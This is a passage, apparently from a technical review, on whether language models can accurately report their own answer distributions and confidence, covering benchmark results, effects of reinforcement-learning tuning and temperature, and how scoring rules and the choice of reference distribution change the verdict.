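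Scores improved when the researchers sampled 20 answers from the model and gave them back to it to summarize. Qwen2.5 72B then scored 84 and Gemma 3 27B scored 96. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 72B's answers, the model's summaries of its samples scored 88, and summaries by people who had seen samples scored 90. Having the samples makes the task much easier because the model only has to condense a distribution that is written out in its context. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not improve, perhaps because it couldn't summarize well enough.

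To see why direct summaries failed, the researchers checked whether Qwen2.5 72B mentioned several answers when its samples actually disagreed.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples disagree | 7% | 39% |

The summaries gave several answers for 67 percent of the questions on which the samples agreed, and for 85 percent of those on which the samples disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries and the samples as nearly independent. The two are somewhat related, but the model listed alternatives far too often when it would have given only one answer.

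The prompts may partly explain this. They asked for a summary of the possible answers, which a model could reasonably take to mean answers that might be *correct*, whether or not it would ever give them. The summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer 74.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than the greedy answers did (71.3 percent). These results are strong evidence that such summaries don't describe the model's answer distribution, but weaker evidence about whether a model could report how often it would give one named answer.

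Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries produced from samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same dataset, which suggests it had memorized particular summaries. This was one fairly small model, so a larger one or a different training method might do better.

Podolak and Verma report in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made the stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, as repeated sampling does. This finding is compatible with the less encouraging *SelfReflect* results, because a model can become better at rating one answer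 without being able to list the others it would give.

### Asking for a frequency

The most direct approach is to ask a model how often it will do something and then count how often it does. Zeng and colleagues do this in FEATURE-RATE, another task in their benchmark. In the coding version, the model reads a programming problem and estimates the probability that its code would have a certain feature if it wrote the code "multiple times with resampling". It may reason briefly in its reply before giving the number. A program then checks the model's actual solutions for the feature.

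In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often it would use any of a list of built-in functions in a short program about nested parentheses. It replied 0.92, explaining that the function `max()` was the usual choice. Only one of its five solutions used a listed function, so the measured rate was 0.20 and the reply scored

$$1 - (0.92 - 0.20)^2 \approx 0.48.$$

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for one success in five runs is about 1 to 72 percent. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between one success in five and a report of 92 percent. If the true rate were 92 percent, the chance of seeing the feature at most once in five runs would be about 1 in 5,000.

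Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, but the average results are also poor. Across six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the mean score on FEATURE-RATE was 0.767, which is an average squared error of 0.233, or a typical error of about 48 percentage points. Always answering "50 percent" would score at least 0.75, because no frequency is more than 50 points away.

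The benchmark's dummy predictor states the model's average rate, which is the best possible constant report, so it must also score at least 0.75. The six models' average *skill* on this task was therefore at most 0.017, though skill may be higher for individual models or particular features. With five runs per question, as in the published examples, noise in the reference would add at most 0.05 to the average squared error, so most of the reports' error comes from something other than the small number of runs.

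In another task, SELF-ACCURACY, the model estimates the probability that it will answer a question correctly. On the math and social-bias questions, the prompt includes the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to work it out and only has to estimate how often it would give that answer. The reference is therefore an ordinary answer frequency.

Showing the model the correct answer may introduce a different error, because the model doesn't have that information when it answers the original question. On one social-bias question, Opus 4.7 chose "Not enough information" in all five runs, while the answer key named one of the people described. When asked to estimate how often it would match the key, it noted that it might choose "Not enough information" but still reported 0.6, when the correct figure was 0. On average, though, showing the answer helped slightly, raising the mean score across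 the six frontier models from 0.759 to 0.789.

CONFIDENCE-RECALL instead compares one self-report with others. The model answers a question several times, stating its confidence each time, and then predicts its average stated confidence in a separate prompt. A model that always said "90 percent" would therefore get a perfect score even if its answers varied widely.

The same distinction matters for the ten-run average in Naphade and colleagues' ethical dilemmas. The average is an answer frequency if each run contributes a choice. If each run instead contributed a probability that the model stated after reasoning, scoring a self-report against the average would measure agreement between self-reports.

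### Predicting the effect of a change

In other tasks in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, a model must predict whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. In one FLIP-DECISION example, a math problem implies that a man weighs 498 pounds, which makes the correct total 623. They added a note that gave his recorded weight as 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when asked whether the note would change their answer, both models replied that it wouldn't, because they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem.

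Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same reply for much the same reason. Its reply was marked correct because the model answered 622 in only three of ten runs, and the task is to predict whether the *most common* answer changes. Since all three models made the same prediction, Opus's correct prediction is poor evidence that it had any specific information about itself. The replies may describe what a careful solver should do, much as the reply about `max()` described what programmers usually do.

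FLIP-RATE asks for the probability that an edit to the prompt will change the answer. It measures this by pairing answers to the original prompt with answers to the edited one and counting how many pairs disagree. Some of those disagreements may come from the model's ordinary variation rather than the edit. In the running example, two independent answers to the same prompt agree with probability 0.365, so an edit with no effect would still have a flip rate of 63.5 percent. A model that correctly judged the edit irrelevant and reported 0 percent would look badly wrong. The measure is sound if the question is whether two separately sampled answers would differ, but a model could easily take the question to be about the edit's causal effect.

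### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They scored the predictions mainly against the model's behavior at temperature 0, so each prediction was either right or wrong. The models generally predicted their own behavior better than different models trained on examples of that behavior did.

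They also sampled the models' behavior at temperature 1 to test whether the predictions were calibrated to the distribution of that behavior. After training, the predictions were reasonably well calibrated. But the test used the probability a model assigned to each prediction, not a percentage that it wrote. The result is therefore evidence about predictions such as "I would choose the long-term option", and doesn't show that a model can state the probability that it would choose that option.

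Zeng and colleagues instead trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. They built the training questions from about 100 other datasets and used each model's own sampled behavior as the reference. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets not used in training. Training on a single task sometimes helped with others, though unevenly. Fine-tuning on example replies did not transfer reliably between tasks.

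Training also changes the behavior that a model has to predict. For most tasks, Zeng and colleagues measured the behavior only once, before training, so the model learned to predict an earlier version of itself. In a separate test, they measured the behavior again periodically during training, and the results did not differ significantly. They attribute this to the training changes being small.

Unlike Binder and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. After training on FLIP-RATE, the Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. They did find a self-prediction advantage when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that a predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself. Training improved models' predictions of their own behavior, but the gains could come from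 general patterns that another model can learn too.

### The experimental settings compared

The studies differ too much to compare their scores directly. *SelfReflect* has the most runs per question but scores prose summaries. In FEATURE-RATE, the model gives a percentage, but the published examples use only five runs. On Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, changing the sampling temperature had little effect on the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, the model they tested this on.

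| Study | Reference | Temperature | Runs | Reasoning before the report | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues (2024) | Share of further answers that don't contradict the first | 0 for the scored answer | 20 | No, one-sentence answers | 0.51 to 0.70; never hedging scores 0.5, constant hedging up to 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | Support among answers from beam search | 1 | 20 | In some prompts | Averages of 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions; up to 0.75 on PopQA with them |
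| Kirchhof and colleagues | Sampled answers | 1 | 50 | With and without | Qwen2.5 72B: 91 for the greedy answer, 94 for a direct summary, 84 after sampling (lower is better) |
| Binder and colleagues | The model's own behavior | 0; 1 for calibration | One at temperature 0; repeated for calibration | No | Models generally predicted themselves better than other models did |
| Zeng and colleagues, FEATURE-RATE | Share of runs with a given feature | Varied in a test on one model | 5 in published examples | Brief | 0.767; always reporting 50% scores at least 0.75 |
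| Zeng and colleagues, SELF-ACCURACY | Share of runs that are correct | Varied in a test on one model | 5 in published examples | Brief | 0.789 with the correct answer shown, 0.759 with it hidden |

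## Models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually train it further to give good answers, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This changes what the output probabilities mean. A self-report that was accurate before the further training can be badly wrong afterwards, even if the model's knowledge of the world stays the same.

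### From predictions to a policy

Suppose people answer a certain question with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives A a probability of $p$ and B the rest, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p),$$

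which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The model does best by matching the frequencies in the text.

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The average reward is then $p$, the model's probability of answering A, and it is highest at $p = 1$. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) likewise says that this objective favors putting probability on the preferred answers over matching how often each answer occurs.

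This holds even when the right answer is uncertain, just as always guessing heads was most accurate for the biased coin. Suppose A is correct on 60 percent of a group of questions that look alike to the model, and B is correct on the rest. If correct answers earn 1, the best policy is to answer A every time, but the best credence in A is still 0.6. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes the related argument that rewards based only on whether an answer is correct encourage overconfident guessing.

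### How a reward changes the old probabilities

Developers rarely maximize the reward alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that doing so can push a model towards a narrow set of outputs that exploit errors in the scoring. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original distribution, $\pi$ the new one and $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, training tries to maximize

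$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for differing from the original.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. The derivative $r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right)$ must therefore be the same for every output. Solving for $\pi$ gives

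$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation in full. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula has roots in statistical physics and control theory, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

With two answers, A and B, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the old probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 54.6. The odds then rise from 1.5 to 81.9, and the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.988.

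Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$, so a temperature of $\ln 81.9 / \ln 1.5$, or about 10.9, would undo this change. The same reward and $\beta$ give quite different results for other starting points.

| Old probability of A | New probability of A | Temperature that restores the old value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.988 | 10.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.973 | None |

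In the last row, training has reversed the order of the answers. Raising the temperature brings A's probability closer to 0.5 but never below it, so no temperature can restore the original 0.4.

The credence can't be recovered from the new probability either. In the group of similar-looking questions, A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, a difference of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, the same as before. So a policy probability of 0.988 can come from a weak push towards an answer that is always right or a strong push towards one that is right 60 percent of the time.

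If the reward depends only on the final answer, the formula applies to answer frequencies too, because every output that ends in A gets the same multiplier. The frequency of 0.598 in the earlier example with two lines of reasoning would rise to about 0.988 under the same reward and $\beta$. Real training methods only approximate this theoretical optimum.

### Fewer different answers

Under the formula, two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training, so training shouldn't favor either one. In practice, the distribution often narrows more than the formula predicts. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing expected reward can put most of the probability on single outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the objective itself, and argues that the penalty only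 counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

*PRISM* (2026) describes the result as concentration on a small set of familiar outputs. For example, when *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 directly to name a US state, the model kept returning a few, such as California and Texas.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing on opinion questions. They had GPT-4o answer as a person with a given age, income, party and other traits, and repeated each combination of person and question 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 of 100 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. A model that always reported "100 percent" for its usual answer would match the observed frequency exactly in those 57 combinations, without any information about individual questions.

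### Can temperature repair a tuned model?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a model that Anthropic had tuned with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities it assigned to answers were poorly calibrated against correctness. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

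The table above makes their success look surprising, since each starting probability needs a different temperature. But some rewards do allow a single repair. Suppose the reward is higher for outputs that the original model found more likely, so that $r(y) = a\ln\pi_0(y)$ for some positive number $a$. The formula then gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + a/\beta}.$$

For one-token answers, this is the original distribution at a lower temperature, and setting the temperature to $T = 1 + a/\beta$ restores the original distribution exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to $a/\beta = 1.5$.

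Human feedback may partly reward text for being likely under the original model. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favor familiar text, which is often text to which the original model assigned high probability. A reward for correct answers has no such link to the original probabilities and can reverse their order. Kadavath and colleagues also restored calibration against correct answers, which doesn't show that they recovered the original distribution.

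Newer results make a single adjustment look less promising for models that reason at length. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared answer frequencies with accuracy in models tuned to follow instructions. When these models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on grade-school math, where their most common answer was right more often than its frequency suggested. They were overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition-level problems. Correcting the underconfidence would require a sharper distribution of answers, but that would make the overconfidence worse, so one adjustment can't fix both. A higher sampling temperature would also change every step of the reasoning, and therefore the accuracy that the frequencies have to match.

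The same paper compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third, further tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness makes models overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

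### Stated confidence after tuning

A model's stated confidence might still be well calibrated even if tuning distorts its output probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested this on five models tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model for an answer and the probability that it was correct, then compared that probability with the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common answer. The table gives GPT-4's calibration errors, where lower is better.

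| Questions | Share of ten samples | Stated, one answer | Stated, four candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, GPT-4 listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the highest. Stated confidence did better on all three datasets. But Claude 1 did worse on SciQ when it stated a probability for one answer, with an error of 0.265 compared with 0.216 for its samples.

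The researchers estimated the models' probabilities by sampling because many of the companies didn't release these, although people often cite this result as a comparison with token probabilities. The researchers used each company's default settings, which for Claude included a top-p of 0.7. In the running example, that filter alone would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.625. Some of the overconfidence in Claude's samples could therefore come from the decoding settings.

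These results support reading stated confidence as credence in the answer's correctness. On SciQ, ChatGPT's sampled frequencies were consistently higher than its accuracy, while its stated figures were closer to its accuracy. The stated figures must therefore often have differed from the frequencies, and scoring them as self-reports about output would have penalized them for being better estimates of correctness. These differences were not mistakes by ChatGPT about itself, since the prompt asked about correctness.

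Results are less encouraging for recent reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per math question from Qwen3-8B and two other models. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with an added reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration error fell during training, but it didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy differed by 39.1 percentage points between two math benchmarks, while its average stated confidence differed by only 9.7.

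Their explanation is that the stated number is part of the policy. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model produces. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the model says "90%" with probability 0.99 and "60%" with probability 0.01. Saying "60%" earns a better score, but the push towards it is weak because the model rarely says it. The push is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two figures equally often. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning models on examples that covered the whole range of confidence values.

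*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes an earlier study of everyday inferences that found a similar pattern outside math. People's probability judgments varied by degrees, while those of eight reasoning models leaned towards the ends of the scale. A larger reasoning budget made no significant difference. Current reasoning models therefore may not have the advantage that Tian and colleagues found in 2023.

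### Stating one distribution and sampling another

Two 2026 studies gave models a distribution in the prompt and checked whether they could draw from it. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate runs at temperature 1, it picked A every time. When they reversed the probabilities, it picked B every time. The model used the instruction to choose the more likely option, which is sensible when guessing but not when drawing at random.

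The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Across five targets, GPT-4o's draws had an average error of 0.52. When it instead listed 20 examples in one reply, or wrote out the probabilities for a program to sample from, the error was 0.03.

The logits explain why temperature couldn't help. For the 70/30 target, the logit of A exceeded that of B by 14.75, whereas a true 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85. A temperature of about 17 would be necessary. For a target of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, the gap between the top two options was more than 16, and the temperature would have to be at least

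$$\frac{16}{\ln(0.40/0.30)} \approx 56.$$

OpenAI's service allows a temperature of at most 2. Even a temperature of 56 would correct only the ratio between the probabilities of the top two options, and the probabilities of the other three might still be wrong.

Other stages of training also raise the error. Jang and colleagues measured the open model OLMo-2 after each stage of its training. Its average error was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The last stage added the least, though its effect may depend on the earlier ones. A Mistral model also had a higher error than its pretrained version, 0.45 against 0.20, and its developers describe only fine-tuning on examples.

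The other study, by Arabi and colleagues, used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. This reversal is like the one in the last row of the first table, and no temperature can bring the probability of heads below 0.5. On 100 targets of kinds not used in training, even the best temperature for each target removed only 19 percent of the error, after allowing for the noise a perfect sampler would show.

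Arabi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fix the problem. They sampled 64 outputs for each prompt and gave each output a reward of

$$2\,(\text{target probability} - \text{share of the other outputs with the same result}).$$

If a coin should land heads 70 percent of the time and the other 63 outputs are all heads, one more head gets a reward of −0.6 and a tail gets +0.6. This training lowered the probability of heads for the 0.005 coin from 0.678 to 0.041. The training removed 79 percent of the error on most of the training targets and 36 percent on the new kinds. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to vary its answers if the reward depends on how often each answer appears.

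The two studies mean different things by "stating a distribution." GPT-4o wrote out accurate probabilities. The small Qwen model could usually name the distribution's type and parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were about as wrong as its draws.

In both cases, the prompt had already specified the distribution, so a model could answer "70 percent A" by repeating the prompt. An accurate self-report from GPT-4o would have been "I will pick A every time," and a self-report of "70 percent" would have been off by 30 percentage points. These experiments don't show whether a model could give the accurate report, but they do show that a correct description of a distribution is no evidence that the model's outputs follow it.

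Knowing the policy might not help a model change it. In one condition, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how often it had produced each answer in earlier runs and asked it to match the target. The average error fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. But after training like that of Arabi and colleagues, a model could give a fairly accurate self-report just by repeating the target from the prompt, which would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

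### What a mismatch could mean

Suppose a tuned model reports that it would answer A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, but it answers A in 97 percent of runs. The simplest reading is that the model has poor information about its own policy. But the 60 percent could also be an accurate credence that A is right, or it could match how often people answer A. It could also match the original model's probability of answering A, since training with a reward difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of about 0.33 would change probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.97 and 0.03.

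If the question was clearly about the model's own output, the report is wrong by 37 percentage points under all of these readings, and the last three only explain where the number came from. If the question was "How confident are you in A?", the same report could be correct under the credence reading.

Several studies show that models can state distributions found in text or in human populations more accurately than they can sample from them. *Verbalized Sampling* asked Claude Sonnet 4 for several state names with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the names' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). Jhang points out that this kind of comparison tests whether the numbers match how often an answer occurs, not whether they match the chance that a claim is true.

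Jang and colleagues found a similar gap on 100 survey questions. GPT-4o's estimates of how Americans had answered had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers it gave while playing 100 different people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models also described human responses more accurately than they simulated them. Centaur-70B, a model built specifically for human behavior, showed the opposite pattern, ranking second when simulating people one at a time and last when stating the distribution.

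These results make the human-text reading plausible, because the models clearly have such information and can express it in numbers. They don't establish that reading for self-reports, because the survey prompts asked about a population, so describing the population was the correct reply.

A direct test would change the policy without changing the other candidate distributions. Researchers could take a question of taste on which the original model and human text both split about 60/40 between A and B, train the model to answer B, and then ask again how often it would give each answer. A report based on the current policy should move towards B, while one based on the original model or on human text should stay near 60/40. The training shouldn't include examples of self-reports, or the model might learn the new report directly.

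To separate the remaining readings, researchers need questions on which the candidate distributions differ. For one question, answer A might have a probability of 0.97 in the tuned model and 0.60 in the original, appear in 80 percent of human answers, and be correct on 30 percent of similar questions. Over many such questions, researchers could check which of the four values the model's reports follow most closely. OLMo-2 is well suited to this test because its developers have released a version from every stage of training. The original model's mistakes would be especially useful. Gupta and colleagues found that pretrained models mostly assigned heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, whatever rate the prompt stated. If a tuned model reported a probability in that range for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, and neither its own answers nor human text matched that probability,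 the original model would be the most likely source.

Researchers could also test whether a tuned model contains the right information before it reports a probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* trained small add-on modules for pretrained Qwen models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer, and the same could be done with a tuned model. If the module predicted 97 percent on new questions while the tuned model without it reported 60 percent, the problem would probably lie in the report rather than in missing information. But the module might instead have learned which answers tuned models tend to prefer, so researchers would need to compare its predictions with those of a module attached to a different model.

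A close match between a model's reported probability and its answer frequency needs as much scrutiny as a mismatch, because the match may be a coincidence. Reasoning models tend to state high confidence, and tuned models often give the same answer nearly every time. These two separate tendencies may explain why a model reports 95 percent for answer A and gives that answer 97 percent of the time. If the model were then trained to prefer answer B and still reported 95 percent for A, the original match would have been a coincidence.

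## How the choice of distribution changes the verdict on introspection

Suppose two models both have the probabilities from the running example, and researchers ask each how likely it is to answer A. One reports 50 percent and the other 95 percent. The table gives the squared error of each report.

| Report | Raw distribution (A = 0.50) | T = 0.5 (A = 0.685) | T = 0 (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
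| 95% | 0.203 | 0.070 | 0.0025 |

The model that reports 50 percent does better in the first two columns and much worse in the last. The other model does better once A's probability passes 0.725, halfway between the two reports, at a temperature of about 0.44. Two studies, one scoring against greedy decoding and the other against the raw distribution, would therefore disagree about which model is better at introspection.

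Greedy decoding also makes the test easy to pass. At $T = 0$ the most likely answer always has probability 1, so a model that reports 95 percent for that answer gets a squared error of 0.0025 on every question, even without any information about individual questions.

### Ranking questions instead of scoring percentages

A researcher could ignore the exact percentages and check only whether a model reports higher numbers for questions where its usual answer is more probable. Rank correlation measures this, but it also depends on the reference distribution.

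| Question | Top answer at T = 1 | Top answer at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one rival with 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2: five rivals with 0.1 each | 0.50 | 0.83 |

At $T = 1$, the top answer to question 1 has probability 0.6 and its one rival has 0.4, while the top answer to question 2 has 0.5 and its five rivals have 0.1 each. Lowering the temperature takes more probability from the five weak rivals than from the one strong rival. At $T = 0.5$, the top answer's probability is $0.36/(0.36+0.16) \approx 0.69$ on question 1 and $0.25/(0.25 + 5 \times 0.01) \approx 0.83$ on question 2. The order reverses at about $T = 0.75$, so a model that reports 60 percent for question 1 and 50 percent for question 2 ranks them correctly at $T = 1$ but in the wrong order at $T = 0.5$.

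Researchers who work on image classifiers know that changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images whose order of confidence is A, B, C at temperature 1; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the general condition for such reversals. They can't happen when there are only two possible answers, because the top probability then depends only on the gap between two logits, and temperature divides every gap by the same number. Temperature therefore won't change the ranking in a study that uses only yes-or-no questions, but it can in one that also includes open questions.

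Within a single question, neither temperature nor filtering moves one token above another. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) treats keeping the top choice as a defining property of temperature scaling. The most robust test is therefore to ask a model for its most likely token, or to have it rank A, B, C and D. An outsider who knows the right answer can often guess the model's top choice, but ranking the wrong options is harder. Neither test shows whether the model can tell a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.95, and neither is reliable for long answers, because temperature can change their order.

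### Scoring against single answers

Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities can still score its self-report against the answers it gives, one at a time. To do this fairly, they need a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier proposed squared error in 1950 as a score that forecasters couldn't expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs.

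Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers A, and $q$ its report. A rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest at $q = p$, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. For squared error, the expected penalty is the earlier formula for repeated runs with $n = 1$:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$, so squared error is strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because exaggerating can lower the expected error. If $p = 0.6$, a report of 60 percent has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a report of 100 percent has one of 0.40.

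The $p$ in the formula is the probability with which the program drew A. A researcher who scores reports against sampled answers therefore chooses a reference distribution by choosing the sampling settings, even if the paper doesn't mention one.

| Report | Expected penalty, answers drawn at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 68.5% | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.099 |
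| 95% | 0.453 | 0.286 | 0.0025 |

A different report scores best in each column. Comparing scores across columns would be misleading, because the noise term $p(1-p)$ is smaller when answers are more predictable. Sampling one model at a lower temperature than another could therefore make its reports look better.

The choice of distribution also matters in training. To teach reasoning models to state their confidence, Wang and colleagues built targets from the success rate over 50 sampled responses and the correctness of each response. They proved that the best report under these targets is still the probability that a sampled response is correct. That probability depends on the sampling settings, so the settings used to produce the training data determine which probability the model learns to state.

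The verdict also depends on the scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model gives an answer 95 percent of the time. A report of 100 percent has a lower expected squared error than a report of 80 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the outcome, so the report of 100 percent gets an infinite penalty the first time the model answers differently.

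The negative skill scores on Zeng and colleagues' task left open whether the reports were biased or uninformed. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives a way to tell, by splitting the average penalty into three parts:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the penalty for always stating the overall average. Discrimination is how much lower the penalty would be if each stated value were corrected to the frequency observed when the model states that value. Miscalibration is the penalty added by leaving the stated values uncorrected.

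Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 60 percent of the time on the rest, but reports 70 and 40 percent. Its average penalty is 0.205, which is worse than the 0.1875 it would get by always reporting 75 percent. But its discrimination is 0.0225, while a constant report has none. The model's reports therefore contain information about its own behavior, even though each is 20 percentage points too low.

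### Reading the report

The program also samples the report, so researchers must decide which number to score. In the earlier case, the network gives the reply "50%" a probability of 0.6 and "70%" a probability of 0.4, so the average reply is 58 percent. If a drawn report has mean $m$ and variance $v$, its expected squared error against a known probability $p$ is $(m-p)^2 + v$. Averaging $n$ draws reduces the variance term to $v/n$.

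| Number scored | Error against the raw 0.50 | Error against 0.685 at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest reply, 50% | 0 | 0.034 |
| One drawn reply | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Average of four drawn replies | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Expected reply, 58% | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The most likely reply scores best of the four against the raw distribution and worst against the decoding distribution. Even with the raw distribution as the reference, a researcher could find either perfect self-knowledge or an error of eight percentage points in the same model, depending on how they read the report.

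A single sampled number is often coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, asked for its confidence from 0 to 100 on a broad knowledge test, used just three values in 83.2 percent of its replies. In two open models, the probability assigned to multiples of five closely tracked how often the stated values were round. The paper attributes this to how common such numbers are in training text, so a report of 95 percent may partly reflect how often "95" appears there.

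To get a finer reading, researchers can use the probabilities of the number tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies softmax to the logits of the tokens from 0 to 100 alone, which gives a distribution over possible reports. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, instead take the expected value of each digit and add them up:

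$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit} = d).$$

This is an approximation, because the program returns probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit it drew. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, but there were 630 different expected values.

One study compared three readings of a model's confidence by AUROC, which measures how often a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across four datasets, one drawn number scored 0.661, the mean of four scored 0.678, and the digit expectation scored 0.670. The mean of four took four times as much computation as either of the others. Calibration error was almost the same for all three, at 0.234 to 0.238. The finer readings gave a modest benefit, but the reports were about correctness, not the model's own output.

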